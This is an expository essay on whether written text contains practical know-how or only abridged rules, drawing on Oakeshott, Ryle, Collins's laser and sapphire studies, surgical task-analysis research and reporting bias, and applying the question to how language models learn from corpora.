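# Whether Written Text Contains Practical Know-How or Only Its Explicit Summary

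## Practical knowledge, written rules and the question about text

Know-how is the knowledge a person uses to do something well, such as cooking a meal, riding a bicycle, chairing a meeting or speaking a language. Philosophers usually contrast it with knowledge of facts and rules, which people can write down. Since the 1940s several of them have argued that written knowledge is never enough, so nobody becomes a good cook or a good politician by reading alone. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) made this argument in attacking what he called rationalism, roughly the habit of treating every human activity as a matter of applying the right rules.

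People now apply this argument to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models learn mainly from writing. Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, write that people have not written down everything they know, and that a language model depends on what they managed to put into words. If writing holds only rules and summaries, a program that learns from it should resemble someone who has read every cookery book but never cooked. But most writing is not instruction. People also quarrel, joke, bargain and apologise in writing, and the text may contain some of their skill at these things even where nobody has explained it.

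A cook writes out her method for a soup, with quantities and times, and ends with "season to taste". The instruction is correct, but to follow it the reader needs a sense of taste and some memory of other soups, which the recipe does not supply.

### Technical knowledge, practical knowledge and the abridgment

Oakeshott (1947), in *Rationalism in Politics*, held that every activity calling for skill involves two sorts of knowledge. People can formulate technical knowledge as rules, principles or directions, and so can learn it from a book or a correspondence course. His examples include the Highway Code for English drivers and the cookery book. Practical knowledge "exists only in use" and cannot be formulated in rules. He denied that this made it esoteric, because a pupil can acquire it by working beside someone who practises the activity all the time. Along with the technique, the pupil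 picks up much that the master never set out to teach. A pianist gains artistry this way, a chess player gains style and insight into the game, and a young scientist learns to sense when the technique is leading the work astray.

Oakeshott defined technical knowledge as whatever people *could* formulate, whether or not anyone has done so. If the cook could have written "about a teaspoon of salt to the litre, less if the stock is salty" but didn't bother, she left out technical knowledge. Only what she could not have put into usable words counts as practical. Knowledge is *unstated* if someone could have put it into words but did not, and *unstatable* if nobody can put it into words well enough for a reader to use. Oakeshott's claim is about the unstatable. In a later essay on teaching, which McIntyre quotes in *The Critique of Scientism*, he described judgment as the part of knowledge that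 is "not merely unspecified in propositions" but unspecifiable in them. Much of what recipes leave out is merely unstated, so a missing quantity of salt is not evidence for his view.

Oakeshott also insisted that technical and practical knowledge never occur apart. He rejected the idea that a doctor learns what to do from technique and how to do it, the bedside manner, from practice, because diagnosis already requires both.

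Oakeshott's rationalist believes that technical knowledge is the only knowledge there is. Technique attracts him because it offers certainty, seeming to start from plain ignorance, end complete and fit entirely in a book. Oakeshott traced this ambition to the early seventeenth century and to Francis Bacon, who wanted a method of discovery whose rules an inquirer could learn by heart and apply mechanically to any subject, so that talent would hardly matter. Oakeshott objected that this was "mistaking a part for the whole", and that even the part is less complete than it looks, because readers overlook the knowledge they bring to a book of technique. He argued that nobody can teach even the rules of a game to an empty mind. Someone who knows one game quickly learns the rules of another, but someone who had never met a rule of any kind would be a most unpromising pupil.

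Oakeshott thought the error did most damage in education. Later in the same essay, he says the rationalist offers a training in what can be "learnt from books when they are used as cribs" and lets apprenticeship die out. In a footnote, he gives the wartime example of intelligent civilians who learned the technique of military command without much trouble, helped by printed advice for young officers, but remained at a disadvantage beside the regular officer.

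Oakeshott's 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, *Political Education*, applied the same thought to political ideas; King (1978) reprinted it in *The Study of Politics*. Oakeshott used "ideology" to mean a set of abstract principles, such as "Freedom" or "Equality", that supposedly fixes the ends of politics before any political activity begins. He argued that people first have ways of managing their common affairs, and somebody later reflects on those ways and draws principles out of them. The result is an *abridgment*, a shorter set of rules or principles taken from a practice. On his account, the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 abridged the common-law rights of Englishmen, which had grown out of centuries of day-to-day practice, although it looked like fresh thinking. He thought John Locke's *Second Treatise of Civil Government* was a postscript to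 English habits, although American and French readers took it for a preface to political action. He likewise called the cookery book "the stepchild, not the parent" of cooking, because somebody who already knew how to cook wrote it, and a reader who did not already know roughly what to expect from it could never begin to use it.

Oakeshott thought abridgments had their uses. He compared them to a caricature, which can bring out something in a face that people had overlooked, and he allowed that a short version might help a society adopt another's way of conducting politics. But he objected to treating the short version as a sufficient guide. Whoever wrote it has probably exaggerated one strand of the practice, and followers then pursue that strand without limit. And because the principles never supply all the knowledge that action needs, people fill the gaps with whatever else they know,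 such as how to fight a war or run a factory. Similarly, a novice cook who has only ever salted pasta water, when told to season a soup to taste, may well salt it like pasta water.

Oakeshott said in his 1951 lecture that "to know only the gist is to know nothing". This is surely too strong for cookery, since people who know only the gist of a soup recipe can still make soup. McIntyre complains that Oakeshott never made clear what technical knowledge is worth, since he called technical and practical knowledge twin components of every activity, but his examples show only the need for practical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) gives a more moderate reading, in which rules are tools that people abstracted from practice and cannot use effectively without experience and judgment, which can themselves go wrong. This reading is easier to defend, and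 it is enough for the question about text.

### Other accounts of what people know and do not say

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had published a similar distinction shortly before, and McIntyre thinks it likely that the two men arrived at it independently. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do things. According to Kremer's *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, Ryle was arguing against the doctrine that an action counts as intelligent only because the agent inwardly considers some propositions while doing it. Ryle replied that the intelligence is in the doing. Someone who knows how to make good jokes shows it by making them. If applying a rule well always required consulting another rule, nobody could ever start. Someone who has memorised a thousand recipes but cannot cook has what Ryle called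 the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to possession in the workshop.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He also gave the subject the term *tacit knowledge*, which covers whatever a person knows and uses but has not stated, or cannot state. His remark does not explain why people cannot tell, and *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) criticizes him for this. The paper considers whether skilled action depends on more conditions than anyone could list, or whether the knowledge has a structure that no list could capture, however long. It argues for the structural explanation, and adds that the choice matters because better recording and more computing power would eventually overcome a problem of quantity but not one of structure.

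Whether the obstacle to writing down practical knowledge is its quantity or its structure matters even more for a large body of text than the paper's argument brings out. No single cook could write down every circumstance that affects how much salt a dish needs, but a million cooks, each mentioning two or three in passing, might together cover most of them. A very large collection of writing could therefore hold what no one author could supply if the obstacle is quantity, but adding authors would not help if the obstacle is structure.

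The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that had failed to build a TEA laser from published papers alone. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps each kind tacit.

- *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated for social reasons. People keep secrets, or they do not realise that the reader lacks something, or that it matters. Our cook assumes that everyone knows to add salt a pinch at a time and to taste in between.
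- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. It includes the cook's ability to tell from a spoonful that the soup is nearly there. Collins thought the physics of balancing on a bicycle fully explicable in principle; riders just cannot calculate fast enough to use it.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living there. How salty a soup ought to be varies with the country and the decade, and a hospital kitchen has its own idea of it. Riding a bicycle in traffic is Collins's example, because it takes a sense of what other road users in that place will expect.

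A line as short as "season to taste" draws on all three kinds of knowledge, which relate to text in different ways. Relational knowledge is unstated in the sense given above, so another cook may have written it down elsewhere. A full explanation of somatic knowledge could be in print and still not help the rider. Collective knowledge changes as society changes, so no fixed set of rules keeps up with it, but a society that conducts much of its life in writing leaves many traces of what its members expect.

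### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, whereas everyone discussed so far has agreed that know-how is something other than knowledge of facts. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding, *w*, such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

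An obvious objection to the account is that someone can know a way to do something without knowing how to do it. In setting out the account, *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives the example of Sue, who has read lots of books about riding a bicycle. She may well know of some *w* that it is a way to ride, and still fall off. To deal with such cases, Stanley and Williamson add the condition that the person must know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping it in the way that guides action. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, calls the difficulty the sufficiency problem and illustrates it from football, where someone can know that they should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score. Philosophers have not settled whether the extra condition works. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does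 not adequately solve the problem, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the proposal highly contested.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, what the cook knows about salt is a truth like any other. That would defeat one quick argument against finding know-how in text, which is that know-how is not the kind of thing a sentence can express.

Very little changes for someone cooking from a recipe, however. A person can know a truth without being able to write it down. The cook may know that *this* is salty enough, where "this" means the taste in her mouth, but no phrase in the recipe can identify that degree of saltiness for a reader tasting a different pot. Reading the sentence also doesn't give the reader the practical mode of presentation, as Sue found. The reader still has to learn to season, whether the recipe lacks the cook's practical knowledge, as on Oakeshott's account, or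 whatever turns a known fact into a usable one, as on Stanley and Williamson's.

### How a language model learns from writing

A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. During training, it predicts each next piece in an enormous body of writing, the *corpus*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. In symbols, training reduces the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the piece at position *t* and *p* is the model's probability for it given everything before. Nobody labels some sentences as rules and others as chat, so the model is trained in the same way on a recipe, a complaint about the recipe and a novel with a dinner in it.

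A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It continues documents, so when given a question it may answer it or add five more questions, as in an exam paper. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers put it through *further training*. They commission people to write good answers and train the model on those. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

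What a base model acquires is open to dispute, and the word "tacit" can mislead here. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it: rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. Davies himself had denied that neural networks, which include language models, could have such knowledge. The paper's claim may be correct, but it concerns rules, even if nobody wrote them into the program. Oakeshott's practical knowledge does not consist of rules, so a model could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without having practical knowledge in Oakeshott's.

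Oakeshott's remarks can be used to support either answer. He held that an empty mind can learn nothing from a book of technique, and a model, which begins training with random numbers in it, is as near to an empty mind as anyone is likely to build. Yet he also said, in the 1951 lecture, that people learn politics the way they learn their native language, and that a child learning a language starts with "words in use" and gets to grammar much later, if at all. (He said something similar about morals.) A corpus consists of words in use, and base models learn to write grammatically without being taught grammar as a set of rules, so a reader that starts with nothing can evidently learn at least one practice from text. Writing is the most favourable case because the corpus is full of it, and the soup is a harder one.

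### Three senses of "contain"

People who disagree over whether text contains know-how are often using the verb differently. It has at least three senses.

A text *states* a piece of know-how when one of its sentences expresses the relevant rule or fact. Stated know-how is usually found in *articulated accounts*, texts in which someone describes how to do something, such as recipes, manuals and experts' explanations. The recipe states that the cook should adjust the salt by tasting. An article on cookery in Prospect states more, advising cooks to judge whether food is ready by touching and tasting it rather than by the clock, though a reader can memorize this advice and still undercook the food.

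A text *displays* know-how, and is a *record of performance*, when writing it was itself an exercise of the skill. A tutor's written replies to a confused pupil display tutoring, whether or not the tutor could explain her method, and the written moves of a chess game display chess. Oakeshott came close to this idea when he explained that a painter who writes about painting writes only about technique because he has already said what he has to say about the rest in his pictures. Pictures are not text, but for activities that people carry on in writing, such as correspondence, his argument implies that the corpus contains the practical knowledge, or at least its products.

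A cook who gives the flour for dumplings to the gram but writes "season to taste" for the salt shows some skill at writing recipes. Her choice reflects a sound sense of which quantities a stranger can safely copy. This is a different skill from seasoning, which she did at the pot. Anyone who cites writing about an activity as proof that the text contains the activity itself may be confusing two such skills.

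A text *permits a reader to infer* know-how when the reader can work it out from the text although no sentence states it. Someone with ten thousand soup recipes might notice that the ones with ham or soy sauce call for little added salt, and that those ending in a long simmer tend to put the salting last. If the recipes also had comments from people whose soup was too salty after they used a stock cube, the reader could gain a fair working knowledge of when to hold back. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) has language models do something similar with records of experts' decisions. The models learn from what the experts did in different circumstances, then put the underlying knowledge into words for novices. Any knowledge recovered this way could have been stated before, even if nobody had done so. That would not refute Oakeshott's claim about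 knowledge that cannot be stated, but it would reduce the range of knowledge the claim applies to.

What a reader can infer from a text, unlike what the text states, depends on the reader. A strong chess player can learn a good deal from a game record that a beginner sees only as a list of squares. What can be inferred also depends on which ability the reader is supposed to gain. Someone who has read ten thousand recipes might be able to say when a soup needs less salt, write a better recipe, or season the soup, and evidence of one of these abilities is not automatically evidence of the others.

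### Why a good chatbot does not settle the matter

Current chatbots give sensible advice on rescuing an oversalted soup, and many write working software. If they learned to do this from text, the know-how seems to have been in the text.

Language models are difficult evidence on this question because they did not learn only from a corpus, and the finished skill looks the same from the outside however they acquired it. A model's advice about soup may come from a forum post that stated it, or from inference across thousands of recipes. It may also come from a person whom the developer paid to write or rank answers about cooking, which is something close to teaching. Programming skill is even further from learning by text alone, because a model that has attempted many programming tasks, and been corrected by the results each time, has had practice. Oakeshott never doubted that practice teaches.

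Some would reply that further training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. That may well be true for some skills, and if so, a chatbot's success would be better evidence about its corpus. But this has to be shown for each skill by comparing the model before and after further training. Recent systems complicate the question because many of them learn from images and sound as well as writing. Newly collected corpora also include text that earlier chatbots wrote, so some of the results of further training end up in the next base model's training data.

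The clearest evidence would come from a base model with a known corpus, trained only on writing, preferably writing that predates chatbots. Even then, success would be stronger evidence than failure. If such a model can do something that no sentence in its corpus explains, then the know-how can be inferred from the corpus. If it cannot, the know-how may be missing from the text, or the model may have failed to extract it, and a larger model trained on the same text might succeed.

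## Why practitioners write down less than they know

A cook can leave things out of a recipe for different reasons. She may be unable to say how she judges the salt, she may no longer notice that she tastes the stock first, or she may have explained a step to her apprentice in person and never thought to write it down. A remedy for one of these omissions may not work for the others.

### Rules need judgment to apply them

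Suppose the cook tries to improve on "season to taste" by telling the reader to add salt until each vegetable tastes distinctly of itself. The reader now has to judge what counts as distinct. If the cook adds that the carrot should taste sweet, but less sweet than a raw one, the reader has to judge that too. Each rule that explains how to apply the previous one also takes judgment to apply.

Ryle used this regress against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule first. It resembles Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a rule permitting it. The tortoise then asks for another rule that permits using the first.

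Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, applied the point to school algebra. A teacher can show a pupil how to solve equations in a week, with rules such as "change side, change sign". But the pupil must already know that *x* is the same symbol in chalk or ballpoint and on any day of the week, that it may stand for a different number in the next problem, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Collins observed that as such a list grows, it comes to resemble a list of every past use of *x*, which does not tell the pupil how to interpret a new one.

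The regress is a good argument, but it shows only that every text relies on something the reader can already do. It does not show that some particular thing can never be written down. The cook could have written down any of the missing rules about carrots, though each new rule left a gap somewhere else. She cannot write down the act of applying the rules, so in that narrow sense there is always something no text can state. No text is therefore enough without a competent reader, but most authors already assume one, just as people who write soup recipes assume the reader can boil water.

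People can learn from words without consulting them as instructions. Children learn grammar this way, and the procedure that trains a language model does not consult sentences either. This would answer a defender of Oakeshott who argued that a reader's competence must ultimately come from practice because getting it from another text would restart the regress. The regress also applies to speech and demonstration as much as to writing. An apprentice who watches the cook add salt with her left hand still has to judge whether the left hand matters. Since apprentices do learn, the regress cannot show that instruction is hopeless, and it gives no special reason to doubt written instruction.

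### What experts leave out when they explain

Skilled people also leave out much that they could have said. Training researchers have measured how much using *cognitive task analysis*, a set of methods in which an interviewer asks an expert structured questions about each step and decision in a task.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior residents who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then let them add anything they had missed. The team then held structured interviews and used them to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions (the article gives its length as both 14 and 16). They scored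 transcripts of the filmed teaching against both lists, scoring the steps once for whether the surgeon mentioned what to do and again for whether the surgeon explained how to do it.

| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

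A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), examined how surgeons teach a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught it on film, and three more surgeons helped the researchers establish a master list of 46 items. On average the teachers left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews that followed, each expert first described the procedure unprompted, covering 44% of the list. Questioning raised this to 66%.

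*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which ten trauma surgeons described how to place a shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it unaided left out nearly 70% of the decisions. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) gives a figure of about 70% for complex tasks in general.

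That general figure is tentative. The surgical studies come from overlapping teams and involve between three and ten surgeons each. The colonoscopy study had a single interviewer and no agreed standard, so the researchers scored against a list they had compiled from their own experts' answers. The surgeons were also talking while they operated, and an author, who has time to revise, may do better. The residents could also see steps that nobody described, which a reader of the transcript could not.

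The way the researchers built the lists matters more here than the percentages. The items came from interviews with surgeons, so everything these studies count as omitted is something an expert did put into words when asked. The method cannot detect knowledge that experts cannot put into words, though some items suggest where it might be. One decision on the colonoscopy list is "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". A resident who reads this learns that there is a limit and that she should be thinking about it, but not where it is.

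Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. With years of practice the steps run together and the expert performs them largely without awareness, so that she has "literally lost access" to her own decisions. This seems too strong, since their interviews recovered many of those decisions from the same three people. An expert under questioning may work out what she must have decided rather than remember it, but Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, gives reason to doubt that she would work it out correctly. He compared what researchers did while designing a simulated experiment and analysing its data with their explanations of what they were doing, and found the explanations largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent where the work involved more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem. If that holds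 more widely, some experts' accounts are not just incomplete but describe a method the expert does not use.

Still, learners benefit from what the interviews recover. According to *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, teaching based on cognitive task analysis consistently works better than experts' unaided explanations, more because the information is more specific than because of how designers present it. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* reports that this kind of training shortened hip replacement procedures and reduced errors. A large part of what experts leave out could therefore be written down, and learners would do better if it were.

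Practical know-how rarely gets written down, partly because recording it takes so much work. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours' work to capture one hour of expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. Few manual writers have a trained interviewer to help them for a week.

Expert interviews were less successful when used earlier to build the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s. Programmers questioned experts and encoded the answers as rules. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that these programs failed wherever a task required tacit knowledge, such as recognising when it is legitimate to break a rule. Surgical residents received much the same sort of material, but they were competent readers who had been through medical school and could supply the judgment that the rules left out.

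### The laser nobody built from the literature

In the surgical studies, one person explains a task to another in the same room, but Collins's 1974 study concerned people trying to learn at a distance. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, later known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. Others had assured its builders that the principle could not work. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. The laser also suited a study of how knowledge spreads, because it was clear whether a laboratory had got its laser to work.

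In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the scientists in each, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers he traced involved someone moving temporarily to another laboratory.

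Contact with other scientists did not guarantee a working laser. Scientists came home from a visit, built a laser that failed, and went back with more questions. Two of them described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself, and both attempts failed. One British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. When it did not work, they could not explain why and gave up.

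Collins concluded that the written word does not transmit skills. His interviews partly support this, but they also revealed ordinary reasons for the failures, including secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, which hid a good deal from visitors who did not know what to ask. Competition explained much of this secrecy, since small university departments feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead.

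Another reason was that the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. For one design, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the shape impossible to make, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked well. The source laboratory could have explained in one sentence that a rough shape was enough, but nobody there knew this.

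The literature had improved by the time Collins wrote. A journal had published unusually detailed instructions for one version, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

The best-known detail of the case is missing from the 1974 article and comes from Collins's later accounts. A TEA laser needs a large capacitor, about the size of a car battery, to deliver a very fast pulse of current. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change of current) was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the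 capacitor held in a metal frame close to the electrode, and they copied it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that this could happen without anyone understanding inductance, although whoever first mounted the capacitor that way probably had it in mind. The two arrangements spread as separate traditions, and people explained the difference only later.

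A circuit diagram is an example of an abridgment. It shows which parts connect to which and by convention leaves out how far apart they are, because in most circuits the distance does not matter.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the short lead is a doubtful case of tacit knowledge, since the people who successfully copied it do not seem to have known anything about leads. This is a fair criticism of the word "knowledge", and it makes the case more interesting for text, because it shows that a practice can contain things that none of its practitioners knows. An interviewer could not have learned the length of the lead from a scientist who had merely copied the frame. But a photograph with a scale would have recorded it, as would an inventory of parts and distances if somebody had thought one worth printing.

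In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a later study of a different experiment, Collins (2001) sorted the knowledge that passes between laboratories by personal contact into five kinds. They differ in whether an author could have written them down. Physicists in Moscow had been reporting for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when set vibrating. Nobody in the West could match the measurement until 1999, when a Russian visitor helped a Glasgow team do it.

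| Kind of knowledge | Why the reader misses it | Example | Could an author write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Trial runs need only a rough vacuum, which halves the pumping time | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The author does not realise that the reader needs it | Hang the crystal on a very short thread | Yes |
| Ostensive | It takes pointing or feeling to convey | The right amount of grease on the thread | Not well enough to use |
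| Unrecognized | The author does not know that it matters | The TEA laser's short lead | Not yet |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Forming acceptable phrases in one's native language | Disputed |

Only the third and fifth rows list knowledge that may be impossible to put into words, and the case for the third is weaker than it looks. Collins wrote that there was no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, one of the greases the experimenters used. But a laboratory with a good enough balance could presumably weigh the fat, much as a cook can weigh a pinch of salt, though the figure might not help somebody greasing a thread by hand.

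The information about the thread was in print. A book by the Moscow group contained a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short support. Collins notes that readers could easily have taken this for a schematic drawing, in which lengths mean nothing. That was true of the TEA laser's circuit diagram, but the Moscow diagram was meant literally. A reader needs to know a field's habits to tell the two kinds of drawing apart.

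The Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience from their visitor. They would have accepted a result after a morning of identical readings, but he would go on for days, changing one small thing at a time. Collins proposed that experimenters should report how many months and attempts a result had taken. The only obstacle is the custom of writing up science as though it had been easy. Georgescu and Narayanamurti similarly complain in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that scientific articles almost never document failures and dead ends. They see no intrinsic barrier to recording many of these, but little incentive, because unpublished know-how gives a laboratory an advantage over its rivals.

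### Talk among experts

Talk matters for judging other people's work as well as for building apparatus. Collins and Thorne cite a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper radically questioned whether gravitational-wave detectors, which compare laser beams sent through evacuated tubes, could detect anything. One respondent called it professionally done, with clear figures and a decent text, but the physicists decided not to follow it up.

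Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere. Something about the style was wrong. They had not heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and he had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited one another. The paper also looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, a genre they considered long outdated. Collins and Thorne hold that these criteria are almost entirely tacit and that physicists acquire them in small groups of experts, mostly through speech. They argue that language models cannot access the criteria because they are not included in those conversations.

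"Almost entirely tacit" is hard to accept without qualification, because the respondents themselves gave seven of the eight reasons when asked, much as the surgeons supplied their missing steps. Several of the reasons concern publication and citation, which leave written records. How much each reason should count is harder to say. Collins and Thorne point out that one could build an index of self-citation but would not know where to set the limit, and that their own paper might exceed it because it cites Collins so often. Physicists may be unable to state how they weigh the reasons, though a large number of past verdicts might still show roughly how they do it.

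Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from writing alone, since the written record might make the model unlikely to continue a text in favour of the rejected type of instrument or of fringe journals. But they reply that physicists would not be comfortable replacing their own sense of relevance with a statistical measure, because it would rule out every new idea at the start. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Physicists do sometimes consider a wild idea, especially from a colleague they respect, as they did when Joe Weber claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

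This reply works against a model that only measures how common an opinion is. It is weaker against one that has also learned from the record how physicists treated earlier outsiders, including those who turned out to be right. Collins and Thorne's stronger argument is about timing. When an idea is new, little has been written about it, and experts first settle what to make of it in conversation. Knowledge about the TEA laser's lead developed in the same way, as visitors picked up a habit that was later explained in print. Collins and Thorne accept that such relational knowledge can become explicit, but they add that an active science keeps producing more of it. On this account, the written record is always somewhat behind, though what is missing from it keeps changing. This matters less in activities that change slowly, such as making soup, where a cook who relied on the written record of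 ten years ago would not go far wrong.

Collins is also more favourable to language than his laser study might suggest. In his 2024 paper he says that, in some senses, "language contains practice". He holds that someone who spends long enough in conversation with specialists can become indistinguishable from them in a test that uses talk alone. In his view, words can carry a great deal of a practice, but the right words are mostly spoken, in groups that outsiders do not hear.

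A growing share of those words now leaves a record. Collins and Thorne treat e-mail and text messages between people who have met as a continuation of conversation. But most of this writing is private, so it doesn't enter any corpus. Even published science is only partly available. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that about 35% of the articles in one large index are open access. When they include articles from publishers with public deals to supply AI companies, the available share rises to a little under half, not counting any copies that circulate elsewhere online.

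Public forums probably do more to narrow the gap, both because they are public and because beginners' questions can draw out details that experts leave out. If a beginner writes that his laser will not fire and describes what is on his bench, an expert may ask how long the lead is, a detail the expert might never have mentioned in an article. An interviewer in a cognitive task analysis draws out some of the same knowledge, but on a forum nobody has to pay for the interview. However, a forum cannot help with a detail whose importance nobody has yet recognised, and people who want to keep a secret can stay off it.

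Recorded speech seems to be the most direct answer to Collins and Thorne. They expect models to learn from it and grant its potential, but they call this a dangerous development because expert groups control who takes part in their conversations, while nobody would control a flood of recordings. This objection concerns how to tell good talk from bad, and it leaves open how much of the practice the recordings would carry. They also argue that newcomers need general training in physics before they hear the specialist gossip. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still thinks he lacks something because he never had that training.

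The colonoscopy study suggests that recordings would also be incomplete. Its transcripts recorded the speech of experts who were teaching and knew that they should leave nothing out, yet at least half of the explanations of how to perform a step were missing. A physicist in Glasgow, describing the band of grease that a thread had left on a crystal, told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough" and that this band had looked like slightly less. People who read his remark cannot see the band he was looking at.

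## Facts too obvious to mention

The surgeons and laser builders left out things that their readers needed. Writers also leave things out, usually rightly, because human readers already know them. A soup recipe would be worse if it included an instruction to stand the pot the right way up and an explanation that water makes things wet. But a language model starts with no information about pots or water, and if it is trained only on text, it has to learn about them from what people chose to write.

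### Why common things are rare in writing

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice set out several maxims that people follow in cooperative conversation. One of them, the *maxim of quantity*, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Speakers therefore leave out what the hearer already knows or can easily work out. Someone describing her morning will mention that the bus broke down, but not that she was breathing.

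Writers tend to leave out what is usual and mention what is unusual, so how often something appears in text misrepresents how often it occurs in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Their evidence included Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
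|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

In these figures, "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed", although breathing is far more common than murder. Even the combined count for "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" is a third lower than the count for "murdered". Being late is also mentioned fifteen times as often as being on time.

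A reader can't assume that whatever is rare in text is common in life, because, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, people also write about what interests them, whether or not it is surprising. Brown hair is very common, yet writers mention it more often than red hair (594,997 times against 382,989), though red hair gets far more than its share. An unusual fact that nobody cares about, such as a scratch on someone's left arm, hardly appears at all. The bias also varies with the kind of writing, since sports reporters and financial journalists exaggerate different things.

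Some knowledge may be almost entirely absent. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that people cannot walk through walls and that a solid object cannot be in two places at once, which children learn by moving about in the world before they can read. (Their own paper is now an exception.)

Even a database that people fill by hand can have the same problem. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project to encode common sense for computers. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database from that period were.

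### How a count goes wrong

Suppose a thousand people make soup and 50 of them put in too much salt. Of the 950 whose soup is fine, one in fifty writes something about the salt, which makes 19 remarks. Of the 50 who oversalted their soup, half complain about it online, which makes 25. Someone who estimates from the remarks alone will conclude that 25 of 44 soups, or 57%, are too salty, when the true figure is 5%.

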